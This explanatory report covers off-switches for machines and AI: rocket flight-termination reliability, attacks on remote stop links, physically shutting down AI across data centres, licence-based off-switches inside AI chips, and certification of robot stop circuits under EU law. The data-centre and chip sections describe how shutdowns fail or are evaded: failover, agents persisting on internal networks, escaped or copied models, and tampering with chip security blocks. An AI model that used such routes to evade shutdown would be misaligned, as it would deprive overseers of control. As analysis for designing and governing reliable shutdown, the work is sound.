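The Range Commanders Council requires a flight termination system to have a predicted reliability of at least 0.999, or at most one failure in a thousand uses, at 95 per cent confidence. The confidence figure describes the strength of the evidence for that reliability.

Suppose engineers tried to show this by testing alone. If the true reliability is *r*, the chance that *n* independent tests all succeed is *rⁿ*. They need enough successes that a system with a reliability of only 0.999 would produce such a run no more than 5 per cent of the time:

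0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

That makes 2,995 tests without a failure. A single failure would raise the total to about 4,740. The same calculation gives 299 tests for a reliability of 0.99 and 29 for 0.9, so each extra nine requires about ten times as many tests. Twenty tests without a failure would show a reliability of only 0.86.

No range tests the 0.999 reliability requirement by firing 2,995 sets of charges. The council treats the requirement as met if the system complies with its design rules, its components pass their tests and the whole system passes its checks before flight. Many component tests use harsher conditions instead of large numbers of trials. For example, each component normally goes through eight cycles of heat and cold before acceptance, while sample units go through 24 cycles at more extreme temperatures. Under part 417 of the Code of Federal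 Regulations (2011), the US rules for commercial launches, operators had to predict reliability with a statistically valid model that allowed for storage, transport and handling. In both cases, 0.999 is a prediction based on the system's parts rather than a rate observed over thousands of flights.

Redundancy makes the prediction more plausible. If two identical strings fail independently and either can end the flight, each needs a reliability of only about 0.968, because 0.032 × 0.032 is about 0.001. Engineers could demonstrate that reliability with 94 failure-free tests of one string. But an event that disables both strings once in a thousand flights would alone account for all the failures allowed. The council therefore wants the two strings placed as far apart as possible, such as on opposite sides of the vehicle, and facing different ways where feasible.

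Part 417 applied the 0.999 figure separately to the equipment on the vehicle and to the command system on the ground. A commanded stop needs both, so two systems that each just met the figure would work together about 998 times in a thousand, before counting human error.

The council now cites part 450 as the basis of the rules for commercial launches. Those rules also allow less reliable termination systems. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes one way to show that such a system complies, but the method applies only to single-use systems and doesn't cover their software.

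A robot maker could copy the separate power supply and the duplicate strings. It could also run 2,995 test stops on a warehouse robot in about 50 hours, at one a minute, although repeating the same stop on the same robot would provide little evidence about stopping with worn brakes or on a wet floor. The range's working conditions are harder to copy, because its staff watch the vehicle throughout the flight, over an area they can clear beforehand.

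### Who else can send the command

Remote stops are likely to become more common. The EU's new Machinery Regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a supervisory function. HMS Networks, a supplier of industrial communications equipment, describes this function under the heading of safe remote stopping. Anyone who obtains the stop command can stop the machine, and perhaps every other machine that accepts the same command. A thief could stop a delivery robot to steal its contents, or an extortionist could halt a whole warehouse.

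Test ranges deal with this partly by controlling who can reach the equipment. Range safety staff operate the consoles, with keys and interlocks, and the company flying the vehicle may not trigger termination without their approval. The radio link also needs protection. RCC 319 lists the usual frequencies, and some receivers respond to combinations of tones, so someone who knew the tones and had a strong enough transmitter could in principle destroy a rocket. Digital receivers can be set to accept only messages created with a secret key. An attacker might still record a genuine message and replay it, so each message also needs a counter or time stamp that makes old copies invalid.

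The current edition of IEC 62745 requires protection against unauthorised use only where the application needs it. The draft revision makes this protection compulsory and adds graded levels of protection against jamming and replayed messages.

Secret keys don't prevent jamming, because a jammer only has to drown out the signal. If the machine stops when it loses the signal, anyone with a jammer can halt it. If it keeps running, a jammer can block the operator's stop command. Switching rapidly between frequencies makes jamming harder but not impossible, so the designer still has to decide which outcome is worse. A needless stop is usually the lesser harm for a crane, but an attacker may want to halt a whole fleet of delivery robots as they cross a busy road.

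## Switching off AI that runs in data centres

Engineers design data centres to keep running when the electricity or the network fails. Someone who wants to physically stop a hosted model has to defeat that design, usually in more than one building.

### Cutting the power

Opening the breaker on a data centre's grid supply typically leaves the model running. Grid electricity reaches the servers through an uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries that takes over at once if the grid fails. The batteries last for minutes, which gives diesel generators time to start, and the generators can run for a day or more on fuel stored at the site. Many servers also draw on two separate supply lines, each with its own batteries, so cutting one line doesn't stop them.

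Some machine rooms have an emergency power-off button near the exit, mainly for use in a fire. It opens the breakers between the batteries and the servers on both power lines, and usually stops the air conditioning too. Without a button, staff must keep the generators from starting and open the battery breakers by hand. They could still miss the batteries that some operators install inside the server racks. A popular model can run in several rooms, and the button may cover only one of them.

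Pressing the button cuts power immediately, like a category 0 stop. The servers lose whatever they held in memory, databases may lose recent changes, and a few machines may not start again. An orderly shutdown avoids most of this but relies on software. Staff can instead give the software a few minutes to shut the servers down and then open the breakers whether or not it has finished, as in a robot's category 1 stop.

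Shutting down a server through its software doesn't isolate it, because a small management processor stays on so that administrators can restart the server remotely. Cutting the power doesn't erase the model either. Its weights, the numbers that training produced, stay on the storage drives, and start-up software may load them again when the power returns.

### Cutting the network

Disconnecting a data centre from outside networks stops the model from receiving requests or sending answers out of the building. The servers stay on, which preserves the contents of their memory in case investigators want them. A large site usually has fibre cables from several telecoms companies, entering at different points, and often a separate link that administrators use when the main network fails. Staff have to disconnect all of them. An AI agent working on other machines in the same building can keep running,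 because the internal network still works.

Either cut can also take down a hospital's records or a shop's payments if they run in the same building. Even shutting down a single chip can do this on a smaller scale. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) points out that it also stops harmless work on that chip. Staff can limit the damage by switching off only the racks that run the model, but to find those racks they need information from the scheduling software, which may move the model from one server to another.

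*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that an off-switch works well for a model on known infrastructure. According to the paper, the simple argument for an off-switch assumes that people notice the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and can interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Avoiding a greater hazard is harder in a shared data centre, and tracing the danger to reachable components is harder when a model runs in several places.

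### Why one site is rarely enough

Suppose a company serves a model from Virginia, Ireland and Singapore. Each region normally answers 300 requests a second and can answer 450. Routing software checks each region every ten seconds. After three failed checks, it sends that region's requests to the others, a process called failover.

| Regions without power | Requests sent to each remaining region | Requests answered in total |
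|---|---|---|
| None | 300 a second | 900 a second |
| One | 450 a second | 900 a second |
| Two | 900 a second | 450 a second |
| Three | None | None |

If staff in Virginia press the power-off button, about a third of requests fail for half a minute, and then the service recovers completely. The routing software can't distinguish a deliberate shutdown from a fire. If staff also shut down Ireland, half the requests fail, but Singapore still answers 450 a second. Many companies also have software that starts more copies when demand rises, so the model might soon be running in a fourth region. To stop the service, the company has to disable failover and automatic restarts first, or shut down all three regions at about the same time.

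Either of two contacts in a robot's stop circuit can stop its motors, but an AI running at three sites in three countries stops only if every site is shut down. If each site has a 95 per cent chance of shutting down on time, and the sites fail independently, the chance that all three do so is 86 per cent. For ten sites it is 60 per cent. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ask whether data centres have several independent ways to be shut off. Adding a second independent method at each site, also 95 per cent reliable, would raise the chance for three sites to just over 99 per cent. The two methods are hard to make independent, though, if the same manager has to approve both, or if a government in one of the three countries objects.

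Barnett and Scher use "Off Switch" to mean all the technology, law and institutions that a legitimate authority would need to halt dangerous AI worldwide, rather than a single device.

### Copies that the developer cannot reach

A developer can switch off its own service, but other companies may host the same model under contract, and a thief may have copied the weights. If the developer has released the weights openly, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that nobody can recall or patch a model after such a release, and that users can strip out the data showing where it came from.

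For this reason, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) considers limits on open release essential to most of the halt plans it assesses. It also mentions models that run only on particular hardware, which would make a stolen copy much less useful, but it rates the technology's readiness as low, meaning that no working prototype exists.

Their appendix on emergencies covers an AI system that is already out of control. Several of the measures in it are not physical. Investigators could trace the system to its hardware, for instance through its internet address, and cloud companies and banks could check customers' identities to stop the system from buying more computing power. The appendix also suggests fail-safe mechanisms for stock markets, power grids and supply chains, which may or may not be physical.

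The clearly physical measures are shutting down data centres, shutting down parts of the electricity grid, and using electromagnetic pulse weapons to disable electronics over a wide area. Barnett and colleagues list the last two, along with cyber weapons, as ideas for further research. They think shutting down a system confined to data centres is technically fairly straightforward, but they don't know whether anyone could shut down one that had spread across personal computers.

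Cutting grid power is a poor way to stop a data centre, because its backup generators will start while the homes around it lose power. It would work better against desktop computers, but would do enormous harm to everyone else. An electromagnetic pulse could also destroy equipment that people need for the recovery, and closing a breaker would not undo the damage. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) sets a more modest goal for the first stage of a response, which is to stop the AI from operating freely or spreading, even if it survives.

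### An off-switch inside the chip

The largest models need specialised chips no matter who runs them, so a switch inside those chips could stop stolen and openly released models as well as the developer's own. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed design.

No one can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. Petrie's chip therefore stops unless it keeps receiving permission, much as a crane stops when its handset goes silent. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, each control some simple operation that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data. Permission works as follows:

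1. A block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and the chip's owner passes it to whoever authorises the chip.
2. The authoriser signs that nonce with a secret key. The result is a licence, valid only for that nonce.
3. The block checks the signature with a matching public key, which the manufacturer has built permanently into the circuit. This key can verify a licence but can't create one, so an attacker gains nothing by reading it.
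4. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance. Each operation uses up one unit, and at zero the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

The nonce prevents anyone from using an old licence twice. Petrie considers a million chips with a thousand blocks each, and two licences per block per day for five years. That makes about 3.65 trillion licences. A nonce has 128 binary digits, so the chance that a new one matches any of the earlier ones is about one in 10²⁶. (Petrie's figure is ten times higher because of an arithmetic slip, which makes no practical difference.)

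A chip with a full allowance keeps working after the authoriser stops issuing licences. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't halt legitimate users. The design is therefore too slow for an emergency. It would work better alongside a breaker, because the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. After staff cut the power, the chips could not compute again without new licences, even if someone closed the breaker. The licence requirement would then act like the padlock on a machine's supply isolator, with the authoriser holding the key.

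The large number of blocks defends against attackers with physical access to the chip. An attacker could bypass a single block by cutting a connection or by disturbing the voltage at the moment of the check. With thousands of blocks, the attacker has to defeat most of them without breaking the operations they control, and then repeat the work on every chip. Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a data-centre AI chip.

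Petrie would also mix several block designs in one chip, in case someone finds a flaw in one type of cryptography. One variant avoids cryptography by checking licences against a long list of secret digits that the block shares with the authoriser.

Redundancy also makes accidental stops more likely. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a way that spoiled the chip's results, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have about a 1 per cent chance of such a fault. Petrie acknowledges that faulty blocks could stop legitimate use but expects the usual methods for checking chip components to control the risk.

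### What exists and what is only proposed

Petrie describes a design but reports no prototype. The design's main parts are standard, including compact circuits for checking signatures and generating random numbers, but nobody has yet shown thousands of them working together in an AI chip.

Ansari reviewed the published proposals and sorted them into 20 mechanisms, rating each on a four-step scale from deployable to speculative. "Requires R&D" means that a mechanism is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The ratings for mechanisms that could stop or block AI work include these:

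| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| A cloud company suspends a customer's account | Deployable now |
| Off-switches inside chips | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowing or disabling of chips | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |
| Several parties must sign before a training run begins | Speculative |

The ratings are based on other researchers' claims in the literature, not on tests by Ansari. Ansari does challenge Petrie on one technical point, arguing that 40,000 transistors looks barely enough for a block, because protecting it against attackers who measure its power use or disturb its voltage takes extra circuitry. The blocks could be bigger, since even tripling their size would use only about 1.5 per cent of an H100.

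According to Ansari, even a state would find it uneconomic to edit thousands of chips one at a time, but it might insert a hidden flaw at the factory that affected a whole production run. To detect this, Petrie proposes taking apart a sample of finished chips and comparing them with the design. Ansari's standard for governments is tamper evidence, meaning that inspectors could find traces if a state interfered with its own chips.

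Ma and Forzani propose slowing a chip down instead of stopping it. In a simulation of Nvidia's A100, they restricted parts of the chip's memory system and cut the speed of AI calculations by up to 80 per cent. The chip settled at its new speed in well under a millisecond. Shrinking a shared memory store slowed the stage in which a model reads a prompt but hardly affected the stage in which it writes the answer. Adding delay to that store slowed the writing stage but hardly affected the reading stage. Someone would still have to decide when to slow the chip, and a slower model can still do harm.

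### The dispute over who holds the keys

Whoever issues the licences could use them to shut down a rival company or another country's economy. Ansari argues that many states will refuse to accept foreign control of the licences, and that better engineering alone can't resolve this objection. Petrie proposes splitting the key so that several independent parties must cooperate to issue a licence.

Splitting the key protects against unauthorised licences better than it protects against unwanted shutdowns, because these chips stop when they don't receive permission. If five governments must all sign, any one of them can halt every chip by refusing. If only three of the five must sign, three must refuse to halt the chips, but any three can keep them running over the objections of the other two. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

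Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposes building kill switches into them. In August 2025, it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* after Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged security risks (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025). Nvidia mainly argues that a built-in kill switch creates a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could exploit. It compares the switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the customer's parking brake, and cites the Clipper Chip, a US encryption chip from 1993 with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws.

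The comparison with the Clipper chip only partly holds. Clipper was meant to let the government read private messages, whereas Petrie's blocks only permit or refuse computation. Petrie concedes that sending out the nonces, roughly ten kilobytes of data, may make operators worry about leaks, especially at air-gapped sites.

A stronger objection is that the design has a single point of failure, the authoriser's keys. Thousands of blocks protect a chip against tampering, but all of them depend on those keys. A thief who had the keys could issue unlimited licences, and if someone destroyed every copy of them, the chips would never work again. Petrie recommends keeping backups in different places and using separate keys for separate batches of chips. These precautions limit the damage from one theft or loss, but the owners of each batch still depend on the authoriser to keep its keys safe.

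Nobody can add security blocks to chips already in use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that much of the world's computing power will remain outside any such scheme for a long transition, though the share will fall as new chips arrive. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a switch, older chips would provide half the total after ten months and about 4 per cent after four years. The older chips would still exist, however, and more efficient methods would let their owners do more with them. The four years would also start only once the new chips were ready, and Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years.

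A faster option is to enforce licences through firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, using security features that chips already have. Petrie proposed this earlier but warns that a skilled attacker with physical access might need to defeat only one component. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving each chip a fixed budget of calculations before it needs a new licence. It describes the same trade-off, with enforcement in hardware being more robust but slower to develop.

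US legislators have so far concentrated on locating chips. The Chip Security Act would require makers to verify where advanced chips are, to catch smuggling. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, the bill cannot be read to require features that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Opponents are still concerned, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out that the bill also orders a study of further mechanisms, including a kill switch. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* replies to Nvidia that checking a chip's location by timing its signals requires neither a kill switch nor a backdoor.

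At the end of November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the US to verify the location of their chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported that week that several legislators wanted to attach the Chip Security Act and related proposals to the annual military funding bill. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, plans to propose in 2027 that every advanced chip should have to verify an operating licence before it connects, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). This requirement would be much closer to the kind of control that Petrie designed and Nvidia opposes.

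## How a stop device is tested and certified

An off-switch inside an AI chip can't be certified until someone builds one to test. The stop circuit on a warehouse robot is easier to certify because engineers have decades of practice in working out how often such circuits fail. This discipline, called functional safety, deals with safety functions, which are defined protective actions such as cutting power to a robot's motors when someone presses a button.

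Engineers mainly use two standards to grade stop devices. IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic safety systems in any industry, and grades each safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most reliable. ISO 13849 covers machinery and uses performance levels, from a to e. In both, the grade applies to the whole chain from the button to the brake, so a button advertised as "SIL 3" is one suitable for use in a SIL 3 chain.

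If people need a function no more than once a year, IEC grades it by the average chance that it fails when they need it. For functions in more frequent use, the grade depends on the number of dangerous failures per hour:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed (rare use) | Dangerous failures an hour (frequent use) | Matching performance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ | b or c |
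| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ | d |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ | e |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ | None |

A flight termination system that just met its 0.999 requirement would sit on the line between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

### From a hazard to a required level

Certification starts with a hazard analysis, in which the maker's engineers list the ways the machine could hurt someone during normal use, maintenance and foreseeable misuse. A cart robot might run over a foot, pin someone against a shelf or tip its load on a ramp. The engineers try to remove each hazard by changing the design, for instance by making the robot lighter or slower, and use safety functions to address the hazards that remain.

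The engineers then define each function precisely enough to test it. A definition might be that pressing any of the robot's stop buttons removes torque from both drive motors and applies the brakes, so that a fully loaded robot moving at 1.5 metres a second on a dry, level floor stops within 0.7 metres and stays still until someone resets it. The certificate will cover that function only under those conditions, not on a wet floor or a ramp. It will not cover isolation either. If the buyer wants a switch that disconnects the battery and the radios, the engineers have to define and test that as a separate function.

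Next they decide how reliable the function has to be. ISO 13849 includes a decision tree with three questions: whether the injury could be serious, whether people are often exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. A robot that could break a leg and works among people all day, but moves slowly enough for them to step aside, needs level d. It would need level e if they couldn't step aside, and level c if they could but were seldom near it. Level c is also the minimum that ISO 13850 sets for any emergency stop. The answers are matters of judgement, and changing one can change the permitted failure rate tenfold.

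### The arithmetic of a rarely used stop

Suppose a stop has a single channel and develops dangerous faults, such as a welded contact, at a rate *λ* of 10⁻⁶ an hour, or about one every 114 years. Only a yearly test reveals these faults, so the interval *T* between tests is 8,760 hours.

Just after a successful test, the chance of a hidden fault is zero. It grows steadily, reaching about *λt* after *t* hours and *λT*, or 0.0088, just before the next test. An emergency could come at any time in the year, so the engineers use the average:

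*λT*/2 = 0.0044

The stop would fail in about one emergency in 230, which is within the SIL 2 band.

Now suppose they add a second channel, and either channel can stop the robot. If the channels failed independently, the chance that both were faulty after *t* hours would be (*λt*)², which averages (*λT*)²/3 over the year. But some causes disable both channels at once, such as water in the enclosure or a bad batch of contacts. Engineers call these common-cause failures and write *β* for their share of all dangerous failures. If *β* is 5 per cent, the average becomes:

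(*λT*)²/3 + *βλT*/2 = 0.000026 + 0.000219 ≈ 0.00025

That is about one failure in 4,100 emergencies, within the SIL 3 band. Common causes, which disable both channels at once, account for nearly 90 per cent of that risk, so a third identical channel would barely help. Using a different type of switch for the second channel, or running its cable along another route, would probably help more.

The result also depends on how often someone tests the stop:

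| Time between tests | One channel | Two channels, *β* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1 in 2,700 (SIL 3 band) | 1 in 54,000 (SIL 4 band) |
| One year | 1 in 230 (SIL 2 band) | 1 in 4,100 (SIL 3 band) |
| Three years | 1 in 76 (SIL 1 band) | 1 in 1,100 (SIL 3 band) |
| Ten years | 1 in 23 (SIL 1 band) | 1 in 210 (SIL 2 band) |

The maker's calculation is valid only if the owner carries out periodic checks, called proof tests, on schedule. If the owner tests the single-channel stop every three years instead of every year, it is only a SIL 1 stop, even if its paperwork lists a higher rating.

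A proof test also has to be thorough. Pressing the button on an unloaded robot tests the contacts and the relay, but not whether worn brakes can hold a full load. If the yearly test misses a tenth of the dangerous faults, those faults build up over the robot's whole life. Over 20 years, the single-channel stop's average probability of failure on demand becomes 0.9 × 0.0044 + 0.1 × 0.088, or about 0.013, which is in the SIL 1 band. On a two-channel stop, the tester also has to check each channel separately or rely on the safety relay to compare them.

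Under ISO 13849, engineers estimate the life of a button from the number of presses after which a tenth of samples have failed dangerously. If that number is 100,000 and staff press the button once a week, the average time to a dangerous failure is 100,000 / (0.1 × 52), or about 19,000 years. That figure is not credible because it counts only wear from use, and a button that nobody presses is more likely to seize up from dust or corrosion. The standard limits the error by capping the figure engineers may use at 100 years per channel for most designs.

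### Why a low probability does not earn a SIL

A calculated probability within the SIL 3 band is necessary for SIL 3, but an assessor will ask for a good deal more.

The failure rate is an estimate. It may come from a handbook, a laboratory or the maker's warranty returns, and the actual rate may be higher for robots in a dusty warehouse. IEC therefore limits the SIL allowed for a simple design, whatever its calculated probability of failure. The limit depends on how many faults the design can tolerate and on its safe failure fraction, the share of all failures that either stop the machine or are detected by the circuit's own checks. On IEC's usual route, a simple part such as a relay with a fraction below 60 per cent is limited to SIL 1 in a single channel and SIL 2 in two. With a fraction of 60 to 90 per cent, the limits rise to SIL 2 and SIL 3. The two designs above would therefore qualify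 for the levels that match their probabilities only if at least 60 per cent of their failures were safe or detected. The limits are stricter for complex parts such as microprocessors.

The formulas also leave out design errors. If a programmer reverses a comparison in the relay's software, every copy has the fault from the first day. Such a mistake has no hourly rate, and if both channels have it, the second can't cover for the first. The IEC deals with design errors by regulating how engineers work. They must write down each requirement, trace it through the design to a test, have others review the code and show that they are competent for the task. The rules get stricter as the SIL rises.

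The failure chances of the parts in the chain add up. If the button and relay together fail once in 4,100 emergencies, but the brake fails once in 200, the robot has a SIL 2 stop at best. Replacing the relay with a better one would make almost no difference.

### Fault tests and assessors

After the calculation, technicians create the faults the design is supposed to survive. They cut one wire, bridge the two channels, and hold a contactor closed to imitate a weld. They lower the battery voltage slowly, because electronics can behave oddly when the voltage is too low. They run the robot at full speed with a full load, press the button and measure how far it travels. Other tests expose the circuit to heat, vibration and radio interference. Engineers write down what should happen for each fault before testing it. Usually the robot must stop or, if one channel still works, must not restart after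 the next stop.

The most informative test of a stop button on an AI-controlled robot is to press it while the main computer continuously commands full speed. If the robot stops and stays stopped, the reason the computer might send such a command matters much less.

An assessor who did not work on the design then reads the documents, checks the calculation and watches some of the tests. IEC requires the assessor to be more independent when the risk is higher. A colleague from outside the project may be enough at SIL 1, but at SIL 4 the assessor must come from a separate organisation.

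Three kinds of organisation assess stop devices. Makers assess many of their own products and sign a declaration. Commercial laboratories such as TÜV Rheinland, UL and Intertek issue certificates that buyers ask for even when no law requires them. In the EU, governments designate some organisations as notified bodies, which carry out the independent assessments that EU law requires. The same company can be both a commercial laboratory and a notified body, so a buyer should check which kind of certificate the maker is offering, which function it covers and under what conditions.

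### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive and apply from 20 January 2027. The law firm Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) notes that there is no transition period. However, dealers may still sell products that makers lawfully put on the market before then, and certificates issued under the old directive stay valid until they expire.

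The procedure for showing that a product meets the law, called conformity assessment, depends on the type of product:

| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Emergency stop button sold on its own | The maker |
| Logic unit for safety functions, which would normally include a safety relay | The maker, if it fully applies EU-recognised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Safety component with "self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning | Always a notified body |

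The first row is an inference from two European Union lists. Emergency stop devices are on the list of safety components but not on the list of products that need a special procedure, and the maker assesses any product that is not on the second list.

A notified body can assess a stop device in three ways. It can examine the design and a sample, after which the maker ensures that production matches; it can approve and monitor the maker's whole quality system; or it can check each unit. The maker must keep the technical file for ten years and show authorities the source code if they need it to check compliance.

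The EU-recognised standards in the table are harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A product that follows them counts as meeting the legal requirements they cover. In April 2026 the standards' availability was still uncertain. According to draft minutes, the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, noted that makers of products such as logic units could declare conformity themselves only if updated standards covered all the relevant requirements. The Commission called the first official list of such standards a priority.

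#### What counts as self-evolving

Like most machine-learning models, the model in a camera that spots people and triggers a protective stop usually stops learning before it goes on sale, so it is unclear whether the camera's behaviour is "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company, favours a reading based on capability, which would still include models trained before sale. Gowling WLG goes further and expects every machine that uses machine learning for a safety function to need assessment by a notified body. Both companies advise or test for makers, and neither reading binds a court.

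The Commission's guide, which will give an official interpretation of the regulation, is late and is due by the end of 2026. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running summary by a company that sells compliance software, reports that the expert group endorsed four chapters on 5 November, including one on protecting control systems against tampering. The drafters had not yet agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions.

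Until suitable harmonised standards exist, the camera's maker would probably need a notified body whichever side of the dispute is right. Even if a fixed model doesn't count as self-evolving, the camera is still a device that detects people, and its maker can avoid a notified body only by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. In August 2026, no harmonised standard under the regulation addressed AI, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an overview by a French organisation that works on occupational risks.

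Industry associations asked for a delay of at least 24 months to the rules on safety components that learn, partly because of this uncertainty. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed the delay, arguing that independent assessment is crucial when AI performs a safety function. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that the associations had dropped the request by March 2026 without giving a reason.

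When a learning system is built into a machine, the notified body checks only that system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). On a cart robot with a learning obstacle detector, a notified body would examine the detector, while the maker could vouch for the emergency stop. This is a sensible use of scarce assessors, since stop circuits are much better understood than learning systems. But an owner who sees a notified body's number on the robot might easily assume that the body had checked the emergency stop too.

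#### The July 2026 amendment

In July 2026 the European Union passed a package of amendments, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, under which the AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machines. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, including the rule that people must be able to stop a high-risk system, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the new wording. In the meantime, a machine's AI will count as meeting the Machinery Regulation's requirements on high-risk AI if it follows harmonised standards written for the AI Act.

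The change appears to have made one of the notified bodies' guidance sheets out of date, under which they also check machine-learning safety components against the AI Act.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* calls the result a "two-year limbo". It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and never triggers the emergency brake, leaving no record to show the driver why. The complaint is partly right, because until the Commission acts, the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's rules on training data or quality management.

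The regulation does have some rules for AI, however. Where a machine has self-evolving behaviour, its software-based safety systems must record data on their safety decisions, and those records must be kept for a year. The machine must not act beyond its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The weakness is that the records serve only to prove conformity to an authority that asks for them, so the driver in the example has no right to see them. The delay does not put machinery behind other products, because the same amendment set August 2028 as the date for the AI Act's own rules on AI in products.

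The EU's Machinery Regulation covers only some of the machines an AI might control. It excludes most cars, aircraft, ships and trains, and machines for military or police use. It also excludes computing equipment that falls under the EU's electrical safety laws, so it doesn't cover the shutdown of a data centre. Makers outside the EU must follow the regulation to sell in the EU. Corriere del Ticino's *Macchinari svizzeri, dal 2027 arrivano nuovi ostacoli per l'export verso l'Ue* (2026) reports that some high-risk Swiss machinery will need a second certification in the EU from 2027, because the two sides have not updated their agreement on recognising each other's assessments.

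### Certifying the switch and certifying the AI

A stop circuit has a few dozen parts, each with a handful of known ways to fail, so technicians can test nearly all of them, but there is no such list of failures for an AI model. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, distinguishes three situations. AI can carry out a safety function itself, as when a camera system detects a person and stops a robot. A conventional safety function, such as an isolation switch, can protect people from equipment that AI controls. AI can also help design safety functions.

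For a conventional switch on an AI-controlled robot, the assessor can assume that the model might command anything at any time. The assessor mainly checks whether the model, or any software it can reach, could block the stop, delay it, or reset it without a person. The European Union already requires much of this. Once someone gives a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping, and the emergency stop must work in every operating mode.

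The model can also undermine a stop without touching the circuit. The 0.7-metre stopping distance in the example holds only up to 1.5 metres a second. If the planner can drive the robot at 3 metres a second, the robot will need about 2.1 metres to stop even though the button works, including the 0.6 metres it covers before the brakes engage. A second safety function, outside the planner's control, therefore has to limit the speed. EU law also forbids changes to settings that could create a hazard, whether an operator or the machine makes them, including changes the machine makes while learning.

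The earlier calculation doesn't hold when AI carries out the safety function itself. Contacts fail at random times, but a camera model that misses a person in a dark coat will probably miss the same person every time. A second camera with the same model would tend to miss the same people, so *β* in the formula is close to 100 per cent and the second channel adds almost nothing. A laser scanner would be a better second channel because it fails for different reasons.

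Testing the camera model directly is also expensive. As for any other device, showing at 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than one person in a thousand takes 2,995 detections without a miss. But the tests must represent all the clothes, postures and lighting the robot will encounter. The maker may also have to repeat them after retraining the model, because a new version can fail on cases the old one handled.

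#### Standards for AI and fail-safe design

TR 5469 describes methods but sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. ISO and IEC are turning it into a series of technical specifications, TS 22440, that assessors could certify products against. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, is to contain the requirements, and the committee registered it as a project in May 2024. Part 2 gives guidance. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, gives worked examples. Voting on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, but this is an early stage, with more comments and votes to come. According to BSI, the series keeps the original report's scope, including conventional safety functions around AI, and adds general guidance on how security threats can affect safety.

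The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes standards, took a different approach in IEEE 7009-2024, on the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. The standard covers how the whole system behaves when something goes wrong, and its scope includes ways to measure and test how well it fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong. This makes it useful for design choices that a SIL doesn't address, such as whether a humanoid should crouch or freeze when it loses its link to a hosted model. However, only European standards bodies can write harmonised standards, so a maker that follows IEEE 7009 gains no automatic presumption of conformity in the EU.

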